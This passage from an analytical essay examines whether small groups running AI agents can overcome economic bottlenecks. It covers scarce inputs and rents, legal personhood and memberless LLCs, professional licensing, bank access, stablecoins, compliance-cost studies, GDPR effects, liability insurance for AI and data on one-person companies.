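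In a footnote, he assumed that AI would help build better AI, but less than one might imagine, because the same limits apply. That assumption looks less safe now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and he wants developers to slow down. His company still discusses limits, but with more emphasis on physical assets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a trend towards AI that designs its own successor, "given enough compute". According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, the post argues that chip production, power grids and bandwidth may hold back progress more than intelligence does.

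### Can intelligence get round the scarce step?

The worked examples hold the elasticity fixed, but a group with a thousand times more thinking could use some of it to change how the group works. It might design a robot, persuade an investor or find a method that skips the scarce step. Amodei expects intelligence to make it possible to get round most limits over time. For example, researchers might replace animal experiments with laboratory ones, or new jurisdictions might allow clinical trials with less bureaucracy. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that no way round exists when AI could put more thought into a problem than all of civilization has so far.

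A rise in the elasticity matters even if it stays below 1. In the hearing-aid example, going from 0.5 to 0.9 raises output from 2 to almost 17. Jones and Tonetti allow for part of this effect, since their 0.3 applies to a fixed division of tasks between people and machines, and labour becomes easier to replace once firms can hand over more tasks. But the published estimates already include such adjustments and are still below 1, though they cover a period when people had to invent every machine.

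How long the change takes may therefore matter more than whether it is possible. By Jones and Tonetti's account, Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded in 2019 that bottlenecks may hold back growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, output in the model becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. These results are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in which year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come much sooner, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

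In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) takes the objection to its conclusion. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that enough computing power can eventually do any kind of work, including physical work and therapy. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands too or becomes ever more valuable. His examples include energy production, policing and national defence. If computing power keeps growing, leaving any bottleneck to a fixed number of people would waste more and more of that power, so machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some of the other work, such as hospitality or the arts.

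The argument is convincing for actual work, such as guarding a gate, which robots may one day do. Casting a vote isn't work in this sense, because its value comes from the law counting each person once. In Restrepo's model, every task requires some amount of computing power, and that amount is infinite if no computer can do the task. For a valid vote or a banking licence, it stays infinite until the people who make the rules change them.

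Raising money works differently because it adds to the scarce input without changing the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, a group whose AI helps it get ten times as much factory time produces almost ten times as much. But when every group has an AI that writes excellent pitches, investors still have no more money to hand out. Land in a city centre and seats in a parliament are limited in the same way, so one group can gain only what another gives up.

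### Who gains from owning the scarce input

Suppose many groups compete to rent factory time, each needs one unit of it, and the elasticity is 0.5. Before AI, each group produces 1.0, pays 0.5 in rent and keeps 0.5. If only one group then gets a thousand times more cognition, it produces 2.0, still pays the market rent of 0.5 and keeps 1.5. Once every group has the same AI, they bid the rent up to almost 2.0, and each keeps about 0.002. The groups are then worse off than before AI, and nearly all the output goes to the factories' owners.

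An advantage in AI is worth most while others lack it, which favours insiders at AI developers with unreleased models. They can also use their head start to buy factories, land or licensed companies before the rents from these assets rise, unless the sellers expect the increase and charge more.

An asset should lose this premium once machines can replace it. Restrepo expects workers whose tasks AI can't yet do to earn high wages for a while and then lose the extra pay, and he expects most income to go eventually to the owners of computing power. A group that owns neither the scarce input nor the computers would first pay high rents to the owners of the scarce input and later depend on the owners of the computers. Land and legal privileges may hold their value for longer, since more computing power doesn't create another city centre or require a regulator to issue a second licence.

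## Laws and court rulings on legal persons, licences and bank accounts

In the bank example, perfect paperwork couldn't raise a group's chance of success above its chance of getting the licence. How hard such a step is depends on the rules, and some that sound hard are easy. Suppose three people want to start a business recovering unpaid bills for shops and builders. AI agents would write to the debtors, file the court claims, collect the money and pay the clients, and the founders would do as little as possible. The business would need a legal person to act through, permission to do legal work, and an account that can receive money.

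### Who may form and direct a company

The agents can't sign contracts on their own behalf, because no AI system has legal personhood yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that personhood brings duties as well as rights, and that nobody can imprison software for breaking a duty. Courts therefore look for the person or company that deployed it. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline blamed the chatbot as if it were a legal person. A Canadian tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore court held a company to the consequences of its algorithm's transactions, whether or not any human had foreseen them. If the founders' agents chase the wrong builder for money, the builder can sue the founders' company.

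Legal personhood doesn't depend on whether something can think. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes it as a set of rights, duties, capacities to act and liabilities, which lawmakers can combine differently for different purposes. Companies have long had most of these. The House of Lords confirmed in 1897 that a registered company is a person separate from its members, even if one man effectively owns all of it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) therefore finds no need for a new kind of personhood to let AI take part in commerce. A small group can form a company and have AI agents act on the company's behalf.

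Forming a company in Britain takes little time or money, but the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human and not another company. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity before they can form a company or join an existing one, according to Companies House (2025), the agency that keeps the register. People with significant control, such as those who own more than a quarter of the shares, must verify theirs too. These checks are meant to prevent the misuse of British companies, and three founders with passports could meet all of these requirements. Miller (2025), in *Company directors to provide identity verification from November*, reported that checks on companies that serve as directors of other companies would come later.

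The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, who ultimately owns or controls them (their "beneficial owners"). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that a final rule ends this duty for US companies and US persons, and that FinCEN will delete what they had already reported. The rule took effect on 14 August, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (2026). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The change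 may not be final for domestic companies, according to Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026).

A group that can register its own company has little reason to rent one. If none of the founders wants to be a director, they can hire one, but that person takes on legal duties to the company and may resign. The state can also dissolve a company that doesn't file its accounts. Blycha and colleagues recommend an architecture of their own design that would add another point of control, an official registry tying each AI agent to an identifiable legal person and allowing the authority that person grants to be revoked. They want organizations to deal only with registered agents.

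### Companies with nobody in them

Law professor Shawn Bayern's 2014 paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* argued that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own behalf, without a human or a bank, and that a company with no members would suit such software well. The company would be a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form in which a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of the rules about who decides what.

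Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) describes four steps for putting an LLC under a program's control. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. The LLC adopts an operating agreement that requires it to act on a particular program's output. The founder transfers the program and its equipment to the LLC, and then withdraws. The LLC can still own property, make contracts and sue, but it has no owners, and the program's output counts as the LLC's decisions. It remains subject to regulation, and the state can dissolve it. If someone sues the LLC, the program must be able to hire a lawyer, or the LLC may lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

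Matt Scherer, another legal scholar, raises the main objection, which is that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override the sections that set the rules. New York's section on dissolution lets an LLC without members continue in some cases, and Virginia's statute allows for an LLC that has no members when it is formed. But New York's statute and the model act that many states have copied both set a default time limit for finding a new member, which suggests that their drafters had only a temporary gap between members in mind.

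Bayern also describes ways to get nearly the same result without an LLC that has no members. Two LLCs could be each other's members. An LLC could also have 1,000 scattered human members and require 990 of them to consent to any change, so that they could hardly ever overrule the program. Four friends who all want the program in charge could require a unanimous vote to interfere with it. Bayern argues that one willing state would be enough, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that chartered it.

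The argument is about what statutes permit, and *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* still described it in 2026 as a theoretical possibility. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands have come closest to putting something similar into law, by recognizing decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO's rules are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, and token holders vote on changes (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, *Slaying the Dragon*, 2025). Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021. Blycha and colleagues point out that the law recognizes the organization and not any software inside it, and that people still have to register it.

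LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and is alarmed by it. A company gives a program an identity under which it can trade and build up wealth while hiding that it is a program. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, because a program has no body to catch and no fear of punishment. Four features of company law make this hard to stop:

- Programs can lawfully control most types of company in most countries.
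- A company can move quickly to another jurisdiction.
- Governments, especially in the United States, don't know who controls the companies they charter.
- States compete to sell charters, so a strict state mostly loses business to a lenient one.

Bayern defends only the reading of the statutes and has put off the debate about dangers. Since LoPucki wrote, identity checks have reduced the third problem in Britain, but the American repeal leaves it in place for domestic companies. Arbel (2026) proposes a compromise called the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. Each action would be traceable to a human owner, and the company would own the computing power its AIs need. The AIs would then have something to lose from a lawsuit, so liability could influence them much as it influences people.

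The three founders would gain little from a company without members. Its profits would no longer belong to them, and they couldn't change the program's instructions. Bayern notes that a founder who remains the only member can by default rewrite the agreement at any time and take the gains. That is a drawback if the aim is to free the software, but it suits a group seeking power. Such a group loses almost nothing by having a human owner, so legal personhood is at most a bottleneck for AI systems acting alone.

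Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, as did North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms and all machines from the meaning of "person" in the state code, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and by June Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri also had bills, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

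The sponsors' reasons vary. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that have appointed AI robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run AI systems for public office. Straight Arrow News's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, accepts that aim but objects that none of the laws expires or provides for a scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

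Laws that deny legal personhood to AI probably change little for an AI-run company. Idaho's statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI but preserves the legal status of corporations and other business entities that the state already recognized. An AI-run company would therefore still be a legal person in Idaho. A legislature that wanted to stop AI from running companies would need a rule about who may manage one, like Delaware's requirement that every director of a corporation be a natural person.

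### Permission to practise

Once the venture exists, being a company puts it at a disadvantage in taking debtors to court. A person may argue her own case in an American federal court, and AI can help her prepare it, but a company can appear only through a licensed lawyer. The US Supreme Court restated this rule in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), in which a council of prison inmates had sued over the end of free tobacco for poor prisoners and asked to be excused from court fees. The Court held that only natural persons can be excused from the fees, partly because an artificial entity can't take an oath. Small unpaid bills seldom reach federal court, and many state small-claims courts let an employee speak for a company. But the venture plans to bring claims for other businesses, and doing legal work for others generally requires a licence even where a company may speak for itself.

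In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England, authorized an AI firm to do almost exactly what the three founders have in mind. The firm, Garfield.Law, uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small-claims court. The system drafts letters and court documents, and the client approves each step. The system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. The firm must carry the same insurance as other law firms, and named solicitors remain accountable for everything it does, so it can operate with very few lawyers but still needs some.

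In January 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, in many cases without a doctor approving the renewal. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system could act alone. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so the AI decides only whether the patient should continue it, and it passes doubtful cases to a human. Doctronic is answerable to the state under its agreement and took out malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions.

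The English regulator kept a licensed professional behind every decision, while Utah waived part of that requirement and relied on the company, its insurer and a staged start. Utah's approach helps a small group more because licensed professionals are scarce and the group doesn't need one at the moment of decision. But it is less secure, because the waiver behind Utah's pilot is temporary and covers one company and one task, whereas Garfield holds an ordinary authorization, which it can lose for breaking the rules. A group that relied on such a waiver would need the state to keep renewing it.

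Other states are making the boundary stricter. LexBlog (2026) describes a Tennessee law, in force since 1 July, that forbids developers and deployers of AI systems from advertising them as able to act as qualified mental health professionals. Individuals can sue under the law, so a company may face a lawsuit even if regulators don't act. The law restricts what a company may claim about its AI, but a service that can't present itself as a therapist will have trouble competing with one that can.

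A group without a licence can often work with someone who has one, though the permitted arrangements vary. England has allowed people who aren't lawyers to own law firms for over a decade, so the group could own a firm there and employ a solicitor. Most American states forbid such ownership, with Arizona the main exception. In states that forbid it, the group could sell software to a lawyer-owned firm but couldn't take a share of its legal fees. Many states have similar rules for medicine, and Medvi, a small telehealth company, gets its doctors through other firms.

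A group that hires a professional for her licence also takes on somebody who can refuse. A solicitor risks her own licence if she signs a bad claim, so she has a personal reason to stop one that the owners want to pursue. If she leaves, the firm may have to stop work until it finds a replacement, and the regulator can shut it down. An outsider group has to accept these limits, but an insider group that controls a government can change the licensing rules or appoint the people who apply them.

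### Somewhere to keep the money

The debtors will pay in ordinary money, so the venture needs a bank account. American banks must collect a new customer's name, address and identification number and verify who the customer is. When the customer is a company, a separate rule in force since 2018 also requires them to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. British banks have comparable duties under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. These rules are meant to keep criminals from moving money through companies that nobody can trace to a person.

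The three founders meet these requirements easily, but a company without members would not, because it has no individual to name as the person who runs it. Bayern's argument is about company law, so a bank could turn such a company away without contradicting it. FinCEN's 2026 repeal ended the reports that domestic companies owed to the government, which are separate from the questions a bank asks. If the government no longer collects the names, banks matter more as the place where a company has to show who is behind it.

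American banks' terms usually let them close an account whenever they like, and a bank may well do so when a customer looks risky and brings in little profit. A new company whose software sends thousands of payment demands could look risky. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that drop customers for their politics, religion or lawful business, but the order doesn't protect an unusual business model in the same way as a belief. In Britain, for contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks and payment firms must generally give 90 days' notice and a reason before ending an account, with exceptions such as suspected crime. The founders would then have three months to find another bank, though that bank would have no obligation to take them.

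A group that became a bank would still depend on other institutions to make payments. Banks settle payments with one another through accounts at the central bank, called master accounts in the United States, and a bank without one has to send its payments through a bank that has one. Custodia, a small bank that Wyoming chartered to serve the digital-asset business, applied for a master account in October 2020. In June 2022, still without an answer, it sued, arguing that the law entitles every eligible bank to an account. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused the application in January 2023. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Custodia by two votes to one, holding that the regional Reserve Banks have discretion to refuse such applications.

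A state charter, which is hard to get, gave Custodia the legal right to be a bank but not direct access to the payment system. In December 2025 the Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on a limited "payment account" for institutions that only need to make and receive payments. If the Board goes ahead, more small institutions might get direct access, but only if they are legally eligible, and a debt collection company would not be eligible.

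Most small companies get access to banking through two or three other firms. A company might use a payment app that works through a middleman, which holds an account at a partner bank, and any of the three can cut the company off. When the middleman Synapse went bankrupt in 2024, more than 100,000 people, most of whom had probably never heard of it, lost access to money they had put into financial apps, because nobody could reconcile Synapse's records with those of the banks.

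Cryptocurrencies avoid some of this. Balietti and colleagues explain that Bitcoin's users pay one another from pseudonymous addresses and that no central authority can block or reverse a payment. A program can hold bitcoin without a bank's approval. But bitcoin's price moves too much for most invoices, and a builder in Leeds who owes £4,000 won't pay in it. Stablecoins are digital tokens that a company promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually at one dollar each. They solve the price problem, but the company can refuse a customer, as a bank can.

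The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, makes this dependence explicit in American law. Only approved issuers may offer payment stablecoins in the United States, and they must back every coin with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets. They must also comply with anti-money-laundering law and be technically able to freeze coins under a lawful order. The act takes full effect by January 2027. Issuers could already freeze coins before it passed, and in August 2022 Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze coins at addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned.

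Stablecoins can replace a bank for payments between parties that both accept them, including AI agents, but somebody still has to pay wages, rent and taxes in ordinary money. The exchanges that convert stablecoins into ordinary money check their customers' identity, as banks do. A group that uses stablecoins instead of its own bank depends on an exchange and on an issuer, which holds some of its reserves in banks.

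### Rules on paper and in practice

What people actually do may differ a good deal from what all these rules require. Blycha and colleagues quote the American jurist Roscoe Pound, who in 1910 distinguished "law in the books" from "law in action". The British identity checks are a recent example. In *Millions of directors still unverified*, Geary (2026) reports Companies House's estimate that six to seven million people already on the register had to verify their identity by 17 November 2026. By the end of June, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told the agency they had done so.

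The gap between law and practice can help or hurt a small group. The founders might file claims without a licence for years before a regulator notices, or lose their bank account in the first week despite meeting every requirement. If they win a judgment, their opponent might ignore it, and collecting then depends on court enforcement. The statutes show that the venture needs one human director, a solicitor and a bank, but not how often banks refuse such companies or how much it costs to satisfy them.

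## Statistical studies of compliance costs and liability

The debt-collection founders would meet some rules once, such as the identity check for directors, and pay to comply with others every year. Suppose every company must spend $500,000 a year to monitor payments and file reports. That is 50% of revenue for a company with $1 million in revenue and 0.05% for one with $1 billion. If AI did the same work for $50,000, the shares would fall to 5% and 0.005%. The small company would still spend a thousand times as much per dollar of revenue as the large one, but it could now stay in business.

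Unlike the rule in this example, real rules impose some costs that grow with the business, and many exempt small firms. So the example can't show whether regulation favours large organizations in practice.

### Compliance costs by firm size

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much American firms pay their own staff to comply with rules. They rated 19,636 job tasks from a government database by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% to 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance is defined.

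The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declines. At the peak, it is 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The largest firms therefore still spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest do. The pattern also holds within industries.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the decline in compliance burden above 500 employees partly to fixed costs, because large firms can give the work to a few specialists. The rise below 500 is consistent with the many exemptions for small businesses. The study found no sign that regulators' enforcement efforts explain the pattern. On these figures, mid-sized firms bear the largest burden, and very small firms have no disadvantage against very large ones in day-to-day compliance. A small group would face a heavier burden as it grew toward 500 employees.

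The measure seems to reflect real changes in the law. After Congress tightened the rules on credit cards in 2009, the share rose sharply among card issuers and stayed flat among similar lenders. But it covers only existing firms, and it leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which matters most to a new group. It also leaves out outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys that put outside advice at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a group of ten without a lawyer probably depends on it far more. They also cite a 1995 study by Hopkins that found the smallest firms' paperwork and tax costs were about twice as high, relative to turnover, as those of the largest.

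AI complicates exemptions for small firms, because ten people with AI agents might do the business of 500. Such a firm would keep an exemption based on the number of employees but lose one based on revenue. Recent laws on the most advanced AI models set thresholds by revenue or computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and a law in Illinois also spare smaller developers.

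These thresholds are good evidence that new regulation need not favour incumbents, since the legislators placed the burden on the largest companies. They do little to help a group that rents its AI, though, because such a group isn't a developer. The debt collectors would still have to follow the rules on debt collection and legal practice, which make no exception for firms that use little computing power.

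### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to companies anywhere that handle EU residents' personal data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €400 million, while one with €1 million could be fined up to twenty times its annual revenue, although regulators rarely fine anyone that heavily.

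Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The drop in new apps probably did matter, because developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps.

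A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the apps. Google had begun its first big purge of outdated and low-quality apps around that time, and its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March, weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, roughly the same as before.

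This objection is strong against the finding on exit but weaker against the finding on entry. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. Entry started to fall on both stores in 2017. They attribute this to developers preparing for the law, but the market may instead have been filling up, and there was no good comparison group to test this because the law applied worldwide. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven reported having decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The main data count apps rather than companies, so they don't show whether large developers gained at the expense of small ones.

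Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites with software that posed as a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%.

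By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall. They persisted only in advertising, the category regulators scrutinized most, where concentration was still 6.3% higher than before the law. Regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none to this industry until the end of 2020, so site owners may have stopped worrying. Suppliers' business was also growing regardless of the law, which could have hidden a lasting effect. The study supports the claim that regulation helps incumbents, but suggests the advantage fades unless regulators enforce the rules.

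Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer big suppliers because they seem more likely to comply, which would reduce the websites' own legal risk. If so, a small supplier loses customers even if it complies perfectly. AI could make that supplier's paperwork cheaper and better, but websites would still have to believe that the supplier complies.

Neither study can show how a similar law would affect firms that use AI. In 2018 people did the compliance work. The law also cut advertising income and made companies afraid of fines, and comparing the market before and after the law measures only the combined effect. AI would mainly reduce the cost of compliance, and nobody knows how much of the fall in new apps came from that cost. AI also makes apps cheaper to build, so the number of new apps could rise after a new law even if the law kept many other apps off the market.

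### How much of the bill is thinking

Labour accounts for 93.9% of compliance costs in American finance and 68.4% in manufacturing, according to surveys cited by Trebbi and colleagues. These shares are a rough upper limit on what AI could save. But companies pay for some of this labour because a particular person has to be answerable. A compliance officer reads regulations, which AI can do, but she also signs a statement and can lose her job or career if it is false.

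Suppose $300,000 of the duty's $500,000 cost goes to reading rules, monitoring payments and drafting reports, and the other $200,000 goes to an outside auditor, insurance and the salary of an accountable officer. If AI cuts the first part by 90%, the total falls to $230,000, or 23% of revenue for the company with $1 million. Even if AI cut the first part to zero, the company would still spend 20%. This split is invented, and the real one must vary widely between industries, but the company can't save more than the cost of the work AI is allowed to do.

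AI could likewise help with some of the German developers' complaints but not others. When asked about the difficulties of complying with the GDPR, 85% named administrative burdens and 36% named a lack of knowledge about the details. AI could help with both. But 38% of those who earned money from advertising reported lower revenue under the law, and help with drafting would not let a company use data that the law now bars it from using.

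Waiting for a regulator's decision also costs money. A group that spends $40,000 a month on wages and rent while it waits will spend $480,000 if the decision takes a year. AI can shorten the preparation and reduce mistakes that send an application back. But if it also leads many more people to apply, the queue may get longer, unless the regulator uses AI to work through it.

A group may also have to put its own money at risk, for example by posting a deposit or holding a reserve against claims. Better analysis can reduce the chance of losing that money, but the group still has to have it.

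### Harm that a small group can't pay for

Having little money can limit what a person loses in a lawsuit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm. A court may order her to pay the full amount, but she can lose only what she has, so the victim bears the other $70,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof.

Suppose a person with $30,000 in assets has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 in harm, and could cut that chance to 2% with precautions that take $4,000 worth of effort. The precautions are worth taking overall because they reduce the expected harm by $8,000. But she can't pay more than $30,000, so they reduce her own expected payment by only 8% of that, or $2,400, and she doesn't take them. If she always has to pay for harm she causes, she needs more than $50,000 in assets before the precautions are worth it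 to her. If she has to pay only when she was careless, taking the precautions frees her from liability altogether, and $40,000 is enough.

She also has little reason to buy insurance. At a 10% risk, a fair premium for full cover is $10,000, of which $7,000 would pay for losses she would never bear. Shavell concludes that people with few assets take too many risks, take too little care and buy too little insurance. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found signs that large American firms were exploiting this by leaving hazardous work to small companies with few assets.

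A group with limited assets can still act, but its lack of assets becomes a bottleneck when it needs the consent of someone who might bear the loss. If the debt collectors' agents sue the wrong builder, the builder may seek damages from the shop that hired the collectors, since the shop has more money. The shop therefore has good reason to ask for proof of insurance before signing a contract. For a yearly fee, insurance gives the group liability-bearing capacity, the ability to pay for such harm.

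Governments can also require minimum assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such rules can discourage excessive risks but may also shut out people with few assets whose activity would be worthwhile. Shavell (2005) adds that they help victims collect. Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. If it can't, insurance gives the customer less reason to be careful, and a minimum-asset rule may be better. AI agents might make insurance work better because their logs can record every action, whereas an insurer can't practically watch a human employee all day.

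### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

A small group can get liability insurance only if an insurer will sell it. In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for three kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies to any use or development of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A firm whose AI agents write every letter would get almost nothing from a policy with this exclusion.

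Many American insurers use standard wording from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 ISO has offered three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which together remove coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. Their definition of generative AI, as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. S&P Global reported that AIG, Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims.

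Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may not do so. In July a Verisk vice president who had helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected the forms to spread quickly. But she thought some insurers might hold back, because a policy without AI cover is hard to sell when every business uses AI, or because they would rather charge extra for the risk. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that by October brokers were urging businesses to check their policies. Many policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) relays a report's warning that this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

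Insurance exclusions hurt small groups more than large companies. An uninsured $2 million claim would take 0.2% of the assets of a company with $1 billion, but it would bankrupt a company with $200,000. A large company can also credibly promise its customers that it will pay claims out of its own funds.

However, insurers have started to sell AI cover separately, including to small firms. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, already had malpractice insurance for its system's decisions. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that in November the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says it is designed to cover the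 firm's own losses and claims by others when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe results.

If such policies become common and affordable, liability for AI mistakes will be an ordinary expense for a small group. The policies' usefulness will depend on their price, their maximum payout and whether clients accept them as proof that the group can pay. Shavell's analysis suggests that insurers will limit their losses by tying premiums and payouts to precautions they can check. For example, they could require the debt collectors to have a person approve every claim before an agent files it, which would bring back some of the staff that the agents were supposed to replace.

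## Company data on small firms, finance and computing power

Company records show that some small groups reach large revenues and that their number is growing, so licences, compliance costs and insurance do not stop small groups altogether. The records also help identify what a group runs short of once it can trade legally.

### One-person companies

Ben Broca started a company in December 2025 that sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. According to Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, he has gained 10,000 paying customers and is on track for $10 million in revenue in 2026, without any employees. The article also cites an analysis in which the payments company Stripe found thousands of solo operators with more than $1 million in revenue. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with more than $10 million nearly tripled.

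Such firms are still very rare. Fortune (2026) reports that the Census Bureau counted 29.8 million American businesses without employees, with total revenue of about $1.7 trillion. That averages about $57,000 per business. Even 10,000 solo operators with revenue above $1 million would be about one in 3,000 of these businesses.

Part of the increase may reflect Stripe's own growth. Its payment volume rose 38% in 2024, and a solo operator who switches to Stripe joins the count without earning any more than before. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), a post from Stripe's economics team, acknowledges that Stripe can't distinguish solo operators from employers among businesses that sign up, so the count must use some other way of identifying them. A firm without employees may also pay contractors to do much of its work.

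Census data on business applications don't have this problem. The bureau estimates which applicants are likely to hire from details such as their industry and whether they plan to pay wages. Tedeschi and colleagues report that applications from likely employers stayed roughly level over the 18 months to June 2026, while total applications surged. An application isn't yet a business, and in 2020 many people applied just to get a pandemic loan. But no comparable subsidy exists now, and registrations have also risen in Australia, Finland and France.

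Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. Until 2022 the bureau assumed that any business above certain revenue thresholds must have employees, even if its owner reported none. When it raised those thresholds, the number of large one-person businesses in its statistics jumped.

The revenue gap between top and typical solo-founded companies has widened. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, studied companies formed through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service. In 2025 the median solo-founded company earned 23% less in its first six months than the 2024 median, while revenue at the top decile rose 19%. The top decile earned 61 times the median, up from 34 times four years earlier. The one-year changes imply a ratio of about 39 in 2024, so most of the widening happened in a single year. AI may have drawn in many people with weaker ideas, which would lower the median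 even if nobody did worse than before.

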